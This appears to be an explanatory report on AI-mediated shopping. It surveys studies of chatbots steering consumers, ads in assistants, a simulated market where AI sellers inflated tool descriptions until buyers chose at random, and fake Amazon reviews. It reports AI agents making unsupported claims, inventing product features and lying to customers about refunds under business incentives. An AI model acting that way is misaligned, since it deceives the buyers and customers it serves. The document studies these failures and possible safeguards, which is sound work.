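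Noticing the steering does not seem to protect people much either. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had participants make an imaginary choice between two products with the help of GPT-4, which was told to favor one of them without lying. About 36 percent would have chosen differently if the assistant had favored the other product. Although 61 percent noticed the steering, it still shifted their choices significantly. A far higher share noticed it than in the book experiment, perhaps because favoritism is easier to spot between two products than among dozens.

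Steering can also make people spend more. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 participants 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, others used ChatGPT or Gemini, and others used a version of ChatGPT instructed to push more expensive items. The chatbot users spent more than the search users, by over one euro on average with the customized version, but their purchases had no better customer ratings. They also reported lower trust than the search users and found the task harder.

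Nobody had paid the standard chatbots to do this. They tended to suggest well-known brands, which cost more, whereas Amazon's search favored best sellers. Customer ratings are a crude measure of quality, partly because sellers can buy them. But if the result is right, a chatbot can put small sellers of good products at a disadvantage without any manipulation.

### What raises trust, and whether it matters

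In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 participants, representative of American adults, answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Some participants were told that AI had produced the text, and others saw the same text as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted it less when they thought it came from AI.

Links to sources raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Highlighting the model's certainty about each passage lowered trust, even when some highlights marked high certainty. Explaining how the system worked made no difference on average. People who trusted the answers more spent less time examining them.

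The questions concerned public affairs, such as inflation and gun control, and the links raised trust significantly on only three of the nine topics, so the results may not carry over to shopping. If they do, manipulative sellers would benefit from planting articles, because the chatbot could cite them and the links would make its answer more convincing to people who never open them. An assistant that shows its doubts would also lose trust.

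People's stated trust is also a poor guide to their behavior. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), some participants used *DISARM*, an interface that points out manipulative tactics in a chatbot's advice. They rated the advice as less accurate and expected to rely on it less than a control group did. Both groups lowered their ratings further after the researchers debriefed them. These ratings reflect opinions and intentions rather than behavior, though. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people answered scholarly questions with the help of an AI system. An interface that traced each claim to its evidence made them trust the system less, but they relied on it about as much as before. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a modest change in reliance, and some participants were short of time.

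A shopper who suspects steering can check by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test in which a travel assistant has instructions that favor certain airlines and must recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight costs about twice as much as the other. Ten models with downloadable weights recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials. When the user asked for the table first, the rate dropped to 1.0 percent. For two older OpenAI models, it dropped from 53 percent to zero.

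In the terms of the worked example, a comparison table is another source of information about quality, and it takes one sentence to request. But the instructions in this test only nudged the chatbot gently, and a chatbot told to conceal its purpose might slant the table as well. Some people also need help but don't know to ask for it. When a user described financial distress and the instructions told the assistant to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models named a lender or a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 96 percent of theirs.

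### How far a company would go

In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev work out how much bad advice a company would choose to give if its customers understood what it was doing. In their model, a company sells one product at one price. Some buyers are flexible, and they know the product suits them moderately well. Others are picky. The product is a good match for half of the picky buyers and a bad match for the other half, and only the company knows which buyers are which. It recommends the product to every picky buyer with a good match, and may also recommend it to some with a bad match.

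Suppose, as in the worked example, that a good match is worth 100 to the buyer, a bad match is worth 20, and the product costs 70 to make. Flexible buyers value it at 80. Of 100 buyers, 70 are flexible and 30 are picky. The product is a good match for 15 of the picky buyers and a bad match for the other 15.

If the company recommends honestly, it can charge 100 and sell to the 15 well-matched picky buyers, for a profit of 450. It does better to charge 80 and sell to the flexible buyers as well, which brings 85 sales and a profit of 850. Because the well-matched picky buyers are then paying 80 for something worth 100 to them, the company can also recommend the product to 5 of the 15 badly matched picky buyers without losing sales. A picky buyer who receives a recommendation then has a three in four chance of a good match, so the product is worth 80 to them on average, and they are just willing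 to buy. The company sells 90 units for a profit of 900, and 5 people pay 80 for something worth 20 to them.

The company has no reason to mislead a sixth buyer. If it did, the recommended product would be worth only about 77 on average to a picky buyer, and no picky buyer would pay 80. Cutting the price to 77 would bring them back, but the company would earn less on every sale, and its profit would drop to about 650.

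This is why the model predicts worse advice but not collapse. Among picky buyers, the share of recommendations that are misleading is

(H − V) / (H − L),

where H is the value of a good match, L the value of a bad one, and V the value to a flexible buyer. In the example, this is 20/80, or 25 percent. The threshold at which good sellers leave has the same form, with the production cost c in place of V, and equals 37.5 percent. The company sells to flexible buyers only if they value the product at more than it costs, so V is larger than c and the misleading share always stays below the threshold. Buyers keep following the advice because it remains just good enough to follow.

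Bad advice also isn't always profitable. In the example, if more than about 55 percent of buyers were picky, the company would do better to charge 100 and recommend honestly. Peitz and Sobolev get the same results when one company gives the advice, another sells the product, and the adviser takes a share of the seller's profit. They warn that requiring fully honest recommendations can backfire. Reliable advice lets the seller raise the price to picky buyers, and flexible buyers may then have to use a less convenient channel.

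The company's restraint depends on buyers knowing how often it misleads them, which the experiments call into question. If picky buyers trusted every recommendation, the company in the example could mislead all 15 of the badly matched ones, sell 100 units at 80, and earn 1,000. Trade would continue at the trusting buyers' expense, but they could find out all at once. When every picky buyer gets the recommendation, the product is worth 60 to them on average, less than it costs to make, so an exposed company would have to prove it had changed before picky buyers came back.

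Outside sellers have even less reason to stop, because they share the loss of trust with every other seller that uses the assistant. The company that runs the assistant bears much more of that loss, so it has a reason to police outside sellers, much as Amazon has a reason to police fake reviews.

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which six sellers learned by trial and error how much to manipulate their product descriptions and how much to bid for a high position, while a platform learned how to rank them. A formula based on the known biases of AI models stood in for the shopper's assistant. When the platform ranked products by quality, the sellers' tactics left buyers 9.6 percent better off, measured by quality minus price. When the platform was free to rank by payment, buyers ended up 37.1 percent worse off than in a fair market. In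 a separate test of fixed ranking rules, the sellers' tactics hurt buyers only if the platform ranked entirely by payment.

The reassuring half of this result assumes that better sellers earn higher margins and can therefore afford more promotion, but in the worked example the bad seller has the higher margin. The simulated sellers also could not leave the market, so the simulation could not show good sellers disappearing.

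### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's answers

Assistants already carry ads. Google put ads in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December, according to Maier and colleagues. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. It limited them to adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI later added eight more markets, and on August 18 it announced an expansion to 31 European countries, which would bring the total to 40 markets. By then, tens of thousands of marketers had advertised on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

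These ads are labeled and appear separately from the answer. If OpenAI keeps its promise, they are more like the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which barely changed what people chose, than the persuasive one. The promise matters because the experiments suggest that few users would notice if a company broke such a promise, and Peitz and Sobolev's model suggests that breaking it slightly would be profitable.

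*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a survey of 48 people in April 2025, before the ads arrived. Of those surveyed, 65 percent called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable. More than a third raised concerns about trust and objectivity. The sample is very small, and opinion seems to depend on the price of the alternative. In the experiments in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), people who used ChatGPT for free leaned toward a version with ads, while paying subscribers preferred to keep paying.

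The evidence on what happened next comes mostly from OpenAI. In March 2026, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed the ads. The company chose those metrics and has an interest in reassuring users and advertisers. About 85 percent of users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20 percent saw one on a given day, according to The Star's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). Even an accurate measure of trust at that point would have mostly covered people who had seen few ads or none.

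Sales data show that shoppers still act on what chatbots tell them. In May 2026, visitors sent to American retailers' websites by AI assistants brought in 53 percent more revenue per visit than other visitors, according to Adobe Analytics figures in the Miami Herald's *AI-referred US shoppers browse longer, spend more per visit, data shows*. Adobe sells software to retailers and used the figures to argue that brands should invest in pages that AI systems can read. But an earlier academic study of 973 online shops found that visitors from ChatGPT were less likely to buy than those from Google search, email or affiliate links, according to Modern Retail's *E-commerce sites see low sales from ChatGPT traffic, study finds* (October 2025). Shoppers may have changed since then, or the results may differ because one measured revenue and the other purchases. Neither compared people who had seen ads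 with people who had not, so neither shows whether advertising has reduced trust in the assistants.

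## A market of AI sellers and AI buyers that stopped being informative

In the steering experiments, each shopper made one choice and sellers could not respond. In a real market, sellers watch each other and change their pitch when a rival wins. For their *Toolflation* experiment of October 2026, Tang and colleagues built a market like this with AI agents as both sellers and buyers. They measured every product's quality beforehand, so they could see when buyers' choices were no longer related to quality.

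The products were data tools, programs that collect public information from a website, such as the price of an item on Amazon. Vendors offer them on an online store called Apify, charge for each use, and describe each tool in at most 300 characters.

### Ten tools and 360 questions

The researchers searched the store for "amazon" and kept the ten most used tools, one per vendor. They did the same for Instagram. For each platform they chose 30 targets, such as products or accounts, and 12 pieces of information to ask about each one. That made 360 questions per platform, such as "What is this product's bestseller rank?" Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every target and recorded what it returned. When a buyer later chose a tool, the researchers only had to look up whether it could have answered the question.

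The best Amazon tool answered 92 percent of the questions and the second best 83 percent, while four tools answered none. One of those four was a database of sellers' contact details, which was included because the researchers picked tools by their number of users, not by what they returned. A buyer choosing at random would have succeeded 28 percent of the time on Amazon and 35 percent on Instagram, compared with 98 and 94 percent for a buyer who always chose a suitable tool.

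The AI buyers were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They received each question in a new session, with the ten tools in a new random order. They saw each tool's code name and description, were told that all the tools cost the same, and had to choose one.

Each tool also had an AI seller. The first round used the vendors' original descriptions, and the sellers could rewrite them before each of the next 19 rounds. Before rewriting, each seller saw its vendor's original description, one real record of the tool's output, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its instructions gave it one objective, to be selected more often in the next round, and did not mention honesty.

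All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model. The researchers tested each of five models with both buyers on both platforms, which made 20 markets.

### What the researchers measured

A claim is unsupported if the seller's description offered information that was missing from the output record the seller had seen. Counting these claims measures honesty, because the seller had the contrary evidence. The researchers separately measured accuracy by counting offers that the tool could not fulfill for most of the 30 targets.

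An AI model read each description and marked which of the 12 pieces of information the seller offered. Vague boasts such as "complete data" did not count, so a seller could exaggerate without raising the number of pieces marked. A second model from another company agreed with 97 percent of these decisions on Amazon and 99 percent on Instagram.

The researchers measured how similar two descriptions were by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two descriptions of 40 distinct words each, with 20 in common, would score 20/60, or about 0.33. The researchers averaged this score over all pairs of tools.

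The last measure is how often buyers chose the first tool on the list. The order was random, so buyers who choose based on the descriptions should pick the first tool about 10 percent of the time. A much higher rate means the descriptions no longer help them decide.

### Five seller models, one failure

With the vendors' own descriptions, buyers succeeded on 87 to 89 percent of the Amazon questions and chose the best tool about 63 percent of the time. The table shows the Amazon markets over the last five rounds. The ends of each range are the two buyers' results.

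| Sellers' model | Unsupported claims per description | Similarity of descriptions | Chose first tool on list | Chose best tool | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 0.12–0.14 | 10–16% | 53–87% | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 0.15–0.16 | 9–12% | 8–90% | 83–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.22–0.28 | 10–20% | 41–53% | 89–94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 0.11–0.13 | 11–15% | 21% | 87–90% |
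| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 0.76 | 61–79% | 11% | 29–31% |

Sellers on every model came to offer more than their vendors had, including things their tools mostly could not deliver. The researchers call this toolflation, by analogy with money that loses value as more of it circulates. Under four of the models, toolflation did buyers little harm. Buyers' success rate never ended more than seven percentage points below where it started, and it ended higher in 11 of the 16 markets. Most of what these sellers added was true, and a list of what a tool returns helps a buyer match the tool to a question, so this was an honest form of GEO.

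With DeepSeek sellers on Amazon, the share of choices going to the vendor of the best tool fell from 63 to 21 percent. Buyers did about as well as before because they chose other capable tools instead, so good sellers can lose most of their customers without buyers noticing any change.

With Gemini sellers, buyers' success on Amazon fell from 88–89 percent to 29–31 percent, barely better than choosing at random. On Instagram it fell from 74–80 percent to 40 percent. The result was similar across three runs of one of the Amazon markets, where success ended at 26, 33 and 34 percent. Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini, so they had no obvious interest in finding this.

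### How the descriptions became alike

The seller-contact database shows how descriptions stopped being informative. It answers none of the 360 questions, and no buyer chose it while its description was accurate. In the second rewrite, its Gemini seller began calling it a seller, store and product scraper. By round 4 the seller was also offering prices, stock levels and bestseller ranks, and buyers chose the tool 10 times. By round 6 the seller had copied the opening sentence and list of contents from the descriptions of real product scrapers, and buyers chose the tool 17 times. In round 8 the seller went back to describing a contact database, and nobody chose it. In round 12 the seller described it as a product scraper again, and buyers chose it 40 times.

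The seller kept no memory between rounds and did not need a plan. It saw which tools buyers had chosen and their descriptions, so copying the winners was an obvious way to pursue its objective. Other sellers did the same, and in one round six tools opened with the same sentence. This copying raised the similarity of descriptions from about 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A buyer that reads ten nearly identical descriptions has little to go on except their order. Buyers took the first tool on the list for 61 to 79 percent of the questions, compared with 8 to 25 percent in the other markets. Because the order was random, their choices were effectively random too. In the last round, buyers chose the contact database 35 times out of 360, close to the one in ten expected from random choice. The four weakest Amazon tools' combined share of choices rose from zero to between 25 and 40 percent, where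 random choice would give them 40 percent.

Other researchers have also seen agents choose by position. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools with identical listings, and the first tool's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second position. Tang and colleagues' market listed sellers in random order, so no seller could profit from these preferences for long. On a platform with a fixed order, the tool at the top would win most of the customers once the descriptions had become alike, and the platform could charge a great deal for that position.

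Within the first three rewrites, unsupported claims in all four failing markets exceeded the highest level seen in any of the other 16. Buyers' success fell at the same time or later, and in one Instagram market it held up until round 11. A platform that compared tools' descriptions with what the tools return could have detected the problem early.

### Why buyers kept buying

The recommendations became uninformative, but the market did not unravel. The buyers made 360 purchases in the last round, the same number as in the first.

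The AI buyers were instructed to choose one tool and could not switch to another. The session ended as soon as they chose, so they never learned whether the tool had worked, and they began the next question with no memory of the last. A buyer who can't learn that sellers exaggerate does not meet the first condition for unraveling, which is knowing or suspecting manipulation. The price also could not fall, and no seller could leave. The researchers deliberately hid the vendors' names and usage figures so that any change in the buyers' success could only come from the descriptions, but this also removed the other sources of information that a buyer would normally have.

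With prices and memory, the market could have turned out better or worse. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 to a user and a failed attempt nothing. At a success rate of 89 percent, a user would pay up to 89 for each attempt, but at 30 percent only 30. A good tool that costs 40 to run would have to leave at that price, and the remaining tools would be worse on average, as in Akerlof's example.

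Data tools, however, are cheap. Tang and colleagues paid $8.94 for the 600 runs they used to measure the two sets of tools, or about 1.5 cents per run. At that price, good vendors could probably survive a collapse in what users are willing to pay, and a user could try all ten tools on one question for about 15 cents. Failures are also easy to see, because the answer is missing. An agent that remembered them would soon stop choosing the contact database, and the success rate would recover.

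So the experiment is most relevant to markets where buyers don't learn from experience. Tang and colleagues argue that deployed agents often work this way, because they handle each task in a separate session. Agents would do better if they had a memory or if the platform showed ratings, but neither would help much with credence goods, where the buyer cannot tell that the product has failed.

### The seller's model and its instructions

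Sellers had the same incentive to exaggerate in all 20 markets, and in 16 of them the buyers' only protection was the restraint of the seller models. To test how much instructions could change the sellers' behavior, Tang and colleagues ran ten-round versions of the Amazon market with Claude Code as the buyer. In one version, they added a sentence telling the sellers to describe only what their tools return. In another, they told the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on how often buyers selected them. The table shows averages for the last five rounds.

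| Sellers' model | Instruction | Unsupported claims per description | Similarity of descriptions | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Get selected more often | 3.9 | 0.68 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The same, plus accuracy | 0.8 | 0.25 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Revenue depends on selection | 5.4 | 0.96 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Get selected more often | 0.5 | 0.15 | 92% |
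| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, plus accuracy | 0.6 | 0.18 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revenue depends on selection | 0.5 | 0.17 | 92% |

With Gemini sellers, a one-sentence instruction was enough to rescue the market, and another made it worse. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost identically under all three instructions.

The sentence about accuracy is a weak safeguard, though, because the vendor writes the instructions and may prefer to leave it out. It also doesn't always work. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had competing AI merchants write product listings. The merchants were told to be honest, but they invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, depending on the model. The researchers found no wording that reliably prevented this in every model.

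Training can also make models less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win simulated sales. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent, even when the models were told to stay truthful. A company that trains its sales agent by rewarding sales could therefore make it less honest without intending to.

Models also differ widely in how often they lie when dealing directly with customers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, tested 18 models as customer service agents. They first checked that the model knew the customer was entitled to something, such as a refund, and then gave it a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lied in at most 2 percent of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 36 to 39 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro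 in 52 to 54 percent. Yet the sellers running on a different, newer DeepSeek model in Tang and colleagues' market were among the restrained ones, so a buyer can't safely infer how a model will sell from the company that made it.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. They classed 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. Thirteen models took part, and the more profitable ones were neither more nor less honest. An agent that had received a misaligned email was more likely to send one back, with odds about 1.65 times as high, so dishonesty spread between competitors here too.

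In Tang and colleagues' experiment all ten sellers used the same model, but vendors in a real market choose their own. Vendors of weak tools have the strongest reason to pick a model that exaggerates, or to instruct their model to exaggerate. With the four restrained models, the weak tools received at most 18 of the 7,200 choices in any market, while with Gemini they received between 867 and 1,926. Nobody has tested how many exaggerating sellers it takes to make a market uninformative when the rest are honest.

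### Making claims checkable

Yang and colleagues tried to make honesty profitable for merchants. Their simulated platform could not check merchants' claims and relied on customer complaints, some of them mistaken. When a merchant received more complaints than an honest one would get by chance, the platform lowered its star rating, which reduced its sales. The platform penalized highly rated merchants more severely, because customers check their claims less. Each time a merchant's rating fell, the platform also sent it a note prompting it to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Merchants invented far fewer features under this system than when lying carried no penalty. The same kind of pressure to sell that made the Gemini sellers less honest, because inflated claims won customers, made these merchants more honest when false claims lost customers.

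This approach needs buyers who notice that they have been misled, and it punishes the seller only afterwards. Tang and colleagues propose a more direct one. Buyers cannot check a tool's description, but a platform can see its tools running, so it could publish next to each description a record of what the tool returns. Vendors of good tools would then have proof, and buyers could draw their own conclusions about tools with poor records. The researchers did not test this idea, but they showed that the measurements are cheap, at least for tools whose output a program can check.

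Wang's experiments suggest that the format of listings matters as well. When two tools differed in a numerical limit, such as the largest file they could handle, and the weaker tool's description contained sales language, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool in 49 percent of trials. When the listings showed the limits as separate fields with no sales language, it did so in 88 percent. Most of the benefit came from reducing the effect of the sales language, since without it the model already chose correctly in 84 percent of trials. Warning the buyer that some tools were commercial partners made a difference for only one of five models. Wang did not test whether vendors would fill in the fields truthfully, so a platform would still have to verify them.

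Another option is a deposit that the seller forfeits for making a false claim. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* that enforcing such deposits reduced deception by AI sellers.

### When every skincare brand makes the same claim

The Gemini sellers started with tools of very different quality and ended with similar descriptions. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, studied the reverse case, in which the products are the same and only the marketing differs. They asked three AI models to recommend a skincare product from lists of ten. One product came from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine came from invented brands. All ten had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews.

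The models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials. But when they compared two products, they chose an invented brand 64 percent of the time if its rating was a tenth of a star higher.

In another set of comparisons, the products were identical except that the invented brand's description mentioned dermatologists and a clinical trial with 120 participants, all made up. The models chose the invented brand 73 percent of the time, about the same effect as adding 0.17 stars to its rating. Claims of scarcity and other obvious sales pressure had much less effect.

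Chu and Hou then went back to lists of ten and varied how many of the nine invented brands made this claim, while keeping the known brand's description neutral. The gain in the last column is the probability that the model recommends a brand that makes the claim, minus the probability that it recommends one that doesn't.

| Invented brands making the claim | Known brand recommended | Gain to each brand making the claim |
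|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | +0.802 |
| 3 | 55.0% | +0.150 |
| 6 | 75.4% | +0.041 |
| 9 | 93.8% | +0.007 |

The first brand to make the claim took four fifths of all recommendations. When all nine made it, they shared 6 percent, and the known brand's share returned nearly to where it had started. Each brand still had to make the claim to compete, because in 1,414 trials where some invented brands made it and others did not, the models never recommended one that did not.

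Chu and Hou describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is individually best and all end up worse off than if they had held back, but their figures don't quite show that. If all nine brands hold back, none gets any recommendations, and if all nine make the claim, each gets 0.7 percent, which leaves them slightly better off as long as the claim costs almost nothing to make. Wang's model of two equal tools is a true prisoner's dilemma. If both vendors add praise, they split the customers evenly as before, but each has paid for the text. Wang estimates that adding praise remains the better choice for each vendor unless it costs more than 82 to 92 percent of the income from an even share of the customers.

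The researchers wrote all the claims themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that brands would behave this way. One of the three models, GPT-4o-mini, is an older one from 2024. The known brand recovered to 99 percent of recommendations with Claude Sonnet but only 85 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, so the outcome again depends on the model. Since all ten products were equally good, the experiment can't show whether an honest newcomer with a better cream would have survived among nine false claims.

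### Two arms races

In both experiments, every seller had a reason to copy a claim that won customers, and the claim became less informative as more sellers made it. The skincare models could still see the brand names, so they went back to the brand they knew. In the tool market the names were hidden, so buyers fell back on list position, which was uninformative. Akerlof listed brand names among the institutions that keep markets with hidden quality from collapsing, and here a familiar name limited how much the false claims could change. But a familiar name protects buyers only if the product is good, and relying on it leaves the seller of a better new product with no way to show its quality.

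The races also had different winners. The skincare challengers began and ended with almost nothing. In the tool market, the race moved customers from good sellers to bad ones, where they stayed. The best Amazon tool's share fell from 63 to 11 percent, and tools that could answer nothing ended up with roughly an equal share. Weak vendors still gained once everyone had joined, so they had no reason to want the race to stop.

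Tests in which a single seller manipulates can therefore be misleading, as the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out, because they don't measure how much of the first seller's gain remains once others follow. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) measured this for web pages by increasing the share of competing pages that their owners had rewritten to appeal to AI systems. Every established technique lost effect as that share grew. When 80 percent of competitors had rewritten their pages, a page that relied on a single technique was less visible than an untouched page had been before anyone started. Wen and colleagues' shopping test manipulated one page in each set, so its success rate of about 80 percent is a first-mover figure. Buyers can still be worse off when everyone manipulates. In the tool market, the weak tools together won between a quarter and two fifths of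 the choices after all the sellers had inflated their claims.

Repeated optimization does not always make texts alike. In *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote documents over 20 rounds to resemble those that an AI ranked highest, while another model judged their quality. The rewriting model was told to keep the facts and invent nothing, and the documents became hardly more similar. Even so, the features that the ranking favored became a poorer guide to quality in all six subject areas. For web pages, their correlation with quality fell from 0.20 to 0.10. That correlation was weak to begin with, so the loss is small compared with the one in the tool market. The comparison suggests that descriptions converge mainly when sellers are free to copy each other's claims, true or not.

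Sellers in at least one real market have begun to adapt their texts to AI. Ethayarajh and Frey (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, examined more than six million listings on Etsy, a site for handmade and vintage goods. They measured how much information each listing gave an AI model for making a yes-or-no decision about it. This rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, out of a possible 0.355. According to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, it rose again when ChatGPT gained the ability to search the web in 2024, and the listings did not become significantly less useful to human readers. Copying successful sellers is one of several possible reasons for the change. The measure does not show whether the listings were true, so it can't distinguish helpful detail, which most of Tang and colleagues' sellers added, from invented features, which ruined the Gemini markets.

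## Fake reviews on Amazon

Sellers on Amazon have bought fake reviews for years, and shoppers know about it, but the market still works. A star rating serves much the same purpose as an assistant's recommendation, because shoppers use it to judge a product they can't inspect. Unlike the market of AI sellers, Amazon lets sellers change their prices or leave, and its shoppers can remember bad purchases.

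### How a seller buys a review

For a long time researchers could only infer that some reviews were fake. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, in *Promotional Reviews* (2014), compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from its customers. Honest guests should rate a hotel about equally on both sites, so extra praise on TripAdvisor suggests that the owner wrote some of it. Independent hotels with a single owner, who had the most to gain from fake reviews, had relatively more positive reviews on TripAdvisor, and the hotels next door to them had relatively more negative ones. This shows that owners post fakes, but not which reviews are fake.

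Amazon sellers use private Facebook groups to recruit fake reviewers. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, recorded which products sellers sought reviews for in these groups, and when, and then tracked those products on Amazon. Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, counted 23 such groups in an average week, with about 16,000 members each. Sellers posted 568 times a day in the average group.

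A seller or a seller's broker posts a photo and a short description of the product, but no link that software could trace. A group member who wants it replies privately, buys it on Amazon and posts a five-star review. The review carries Amazon's "verified purchase" label because the purchase was real. The seller then refunds the price, tax and fees through PayPal, and sometimes adds $5 to $10. Many reviewers never test the product or even open the box. Accepting reviews only from customers, as Expedia did, would not stop this.

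Ratings, review numbers and sales rose sharply when a seller began recruiting reviewers, and fell when it stopped. Sellers may promote a product in other ways while they buy reviews, so He and colleagues used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of the reviews, and found that it was large. After the buying stopped, the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that most of the products were poor. Dissatisfied customers warned others, as the theory of experience goods predicts, but only after the seller had made its sales.

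Fake reviews are also cheap. Amazon passes most of the price back to the seller, so a fake review of the seller's own product costs the product itself plus about a quarter of the price in commission, sales tax and payment fees. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, put the median cost at $11.70 and the extra profit over the next four weeks at $55.15. A fake negative review of the closest rival cost more, at $26.48, because the rival keeps the purchase price, and it brought in only $5.21.

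Bad sellers gain the most from fake reviews, as in the worked example. Gandhi and Hollenbeck compare two products that both sell for $25, one costing $15 to make and the other $20. The first seller needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for a fake review, and the second needs 8.1.

### What shoppers believe

Fake reviews can affect a market in two ways. The misinformation effect is the harm from believing false information, such as when someone buys a bad vacuum cleaner because fake reviews praised it. The mistrust effect is the change in shoppers' choices when they doubt all information, true or false. Mistrust can affect even a product category where no seller has bought reviews, if shoppers think one might have.

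To measure both, Gandhi and colleagues collected prices, ratings and sales for about 1,500 products whose sellers had recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020, and for their closest competitors. They then looked for people who had given five stars to several products whose sellers bought reviews. These people wrote an average of 47 percent of such a product's five-star reviews, but only 0.6 percent of the reviews of an honest seller's product. After removing the fakes, the researchers measured quality as the chance that a genuine reviewer was satisfied. It averaged 0.64 for honest sellers' products and 0.41 for products whose sellers bought reviews.

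Fake reviews can hide that whole difference. Suppose a product has 100 reviews, of which 38 are fake and positive, and it satisfies 41 percent of its genuine reviewers. About 25 of the 62 genuine reviews are positive, so 63 of the 100 reviews are positive, almost the same share as for an average honest product.

In July 2023, the researchers surveyed 401 people about bought reviews. On average, participants guessed that 31 out of 100 random Amazon products had them, compared with 19 percent in the researchers' data. Participants then looked at ten real product pages and estimated the probability that each seller had bought reviews. Their estimates averaged 42 percent for products with bought reviews and 39 percent for products without, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

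Reading the reviews didn't help people tell which products had bought them. In a follow-up survey, 100 people could open a sample of each product's reviews, and usually did. The average answer among those who read them was 35.2 percent for products that had bought reviews and 34.8 percent for the others. Shoppers also looked at the wrong clues. They suspected high ratings most and paid little attention to the number of reviews, although a large number is one of the best signs of a credible rating, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

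The probabilities may be less exact than they look, because the payment rule did not reward honest answers. A participant who answered 40 percent earned 40 cents if the seller had bought reviews and 60 cents if it had not. Someone who believed the chance was 40 percent would expect to earn 52 cents by saying so and 60 cents by answering zero. Answering 50 guaranteed 50 cents, so cautious people may have given answers closer to 50. That could be why these answers were higher than the guess of 31 in 100, but it does not explain why participants gave nearly the same answer for both kinds of product.

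### How a discounted rating stays useful

Gandhi and colleagues assume that shoppers are Bayesian, meaning that they combine what they see with what they already believed, according to the rules of probability. In its simplest form, the shopper's estimate is

expected quality = P × (quality if the seller bought reviews) + (1 − P) × (quality if it did not),

where P is the chance that the seller bought reviews. Take the product with 63 percent positive reviews. Its quality is 0.41 if 38 percent of the reviews are fake, and 0.63 if they are all genuine. A shopper who puts P at 31 percent expects

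0.31 × 0.41 + 0.69 × 0.63 ≈ 0.56.

For a product with 80 percent positive reviews, the same calculation gives 0.76. Even if the shopper is more suspicious of the higher rating and puts P at 45 percent, the estimate is 0.74. Both ratings lose some of their value, but the higher-rated product still looks better. Ratings still differ after a shopper discounts them, unlike the Gemini sellers' descriptions, which became useless because they all became alike.

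The researchers' full model also accounts for the number of reviews and for how quality varies among sellers. They combined it with weekly sales data to estimate how these beliefs affect what shoppers buy. When a product's expected quality rises by 1 percent, its sales rise by about 1.5 percent, and when its price rises by 1 percent, its sales fall by about 1.9 percent on average.

### Misinformation without mistrust, and the reverse

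Gandhi and colleagues used these estimates to simulate the same market under hypothetical conditions. To isolate the effect of misinformation, they kept the fake reviews but made shoppers trust every rating. To isolate the effect of mistrust, they removed the fake reviews but left shoppers as suspicious as they were in the survey. In the simulations, sellers could change their prices in response, and products that lost sales fell in the search results and received fewer genuine reviews.

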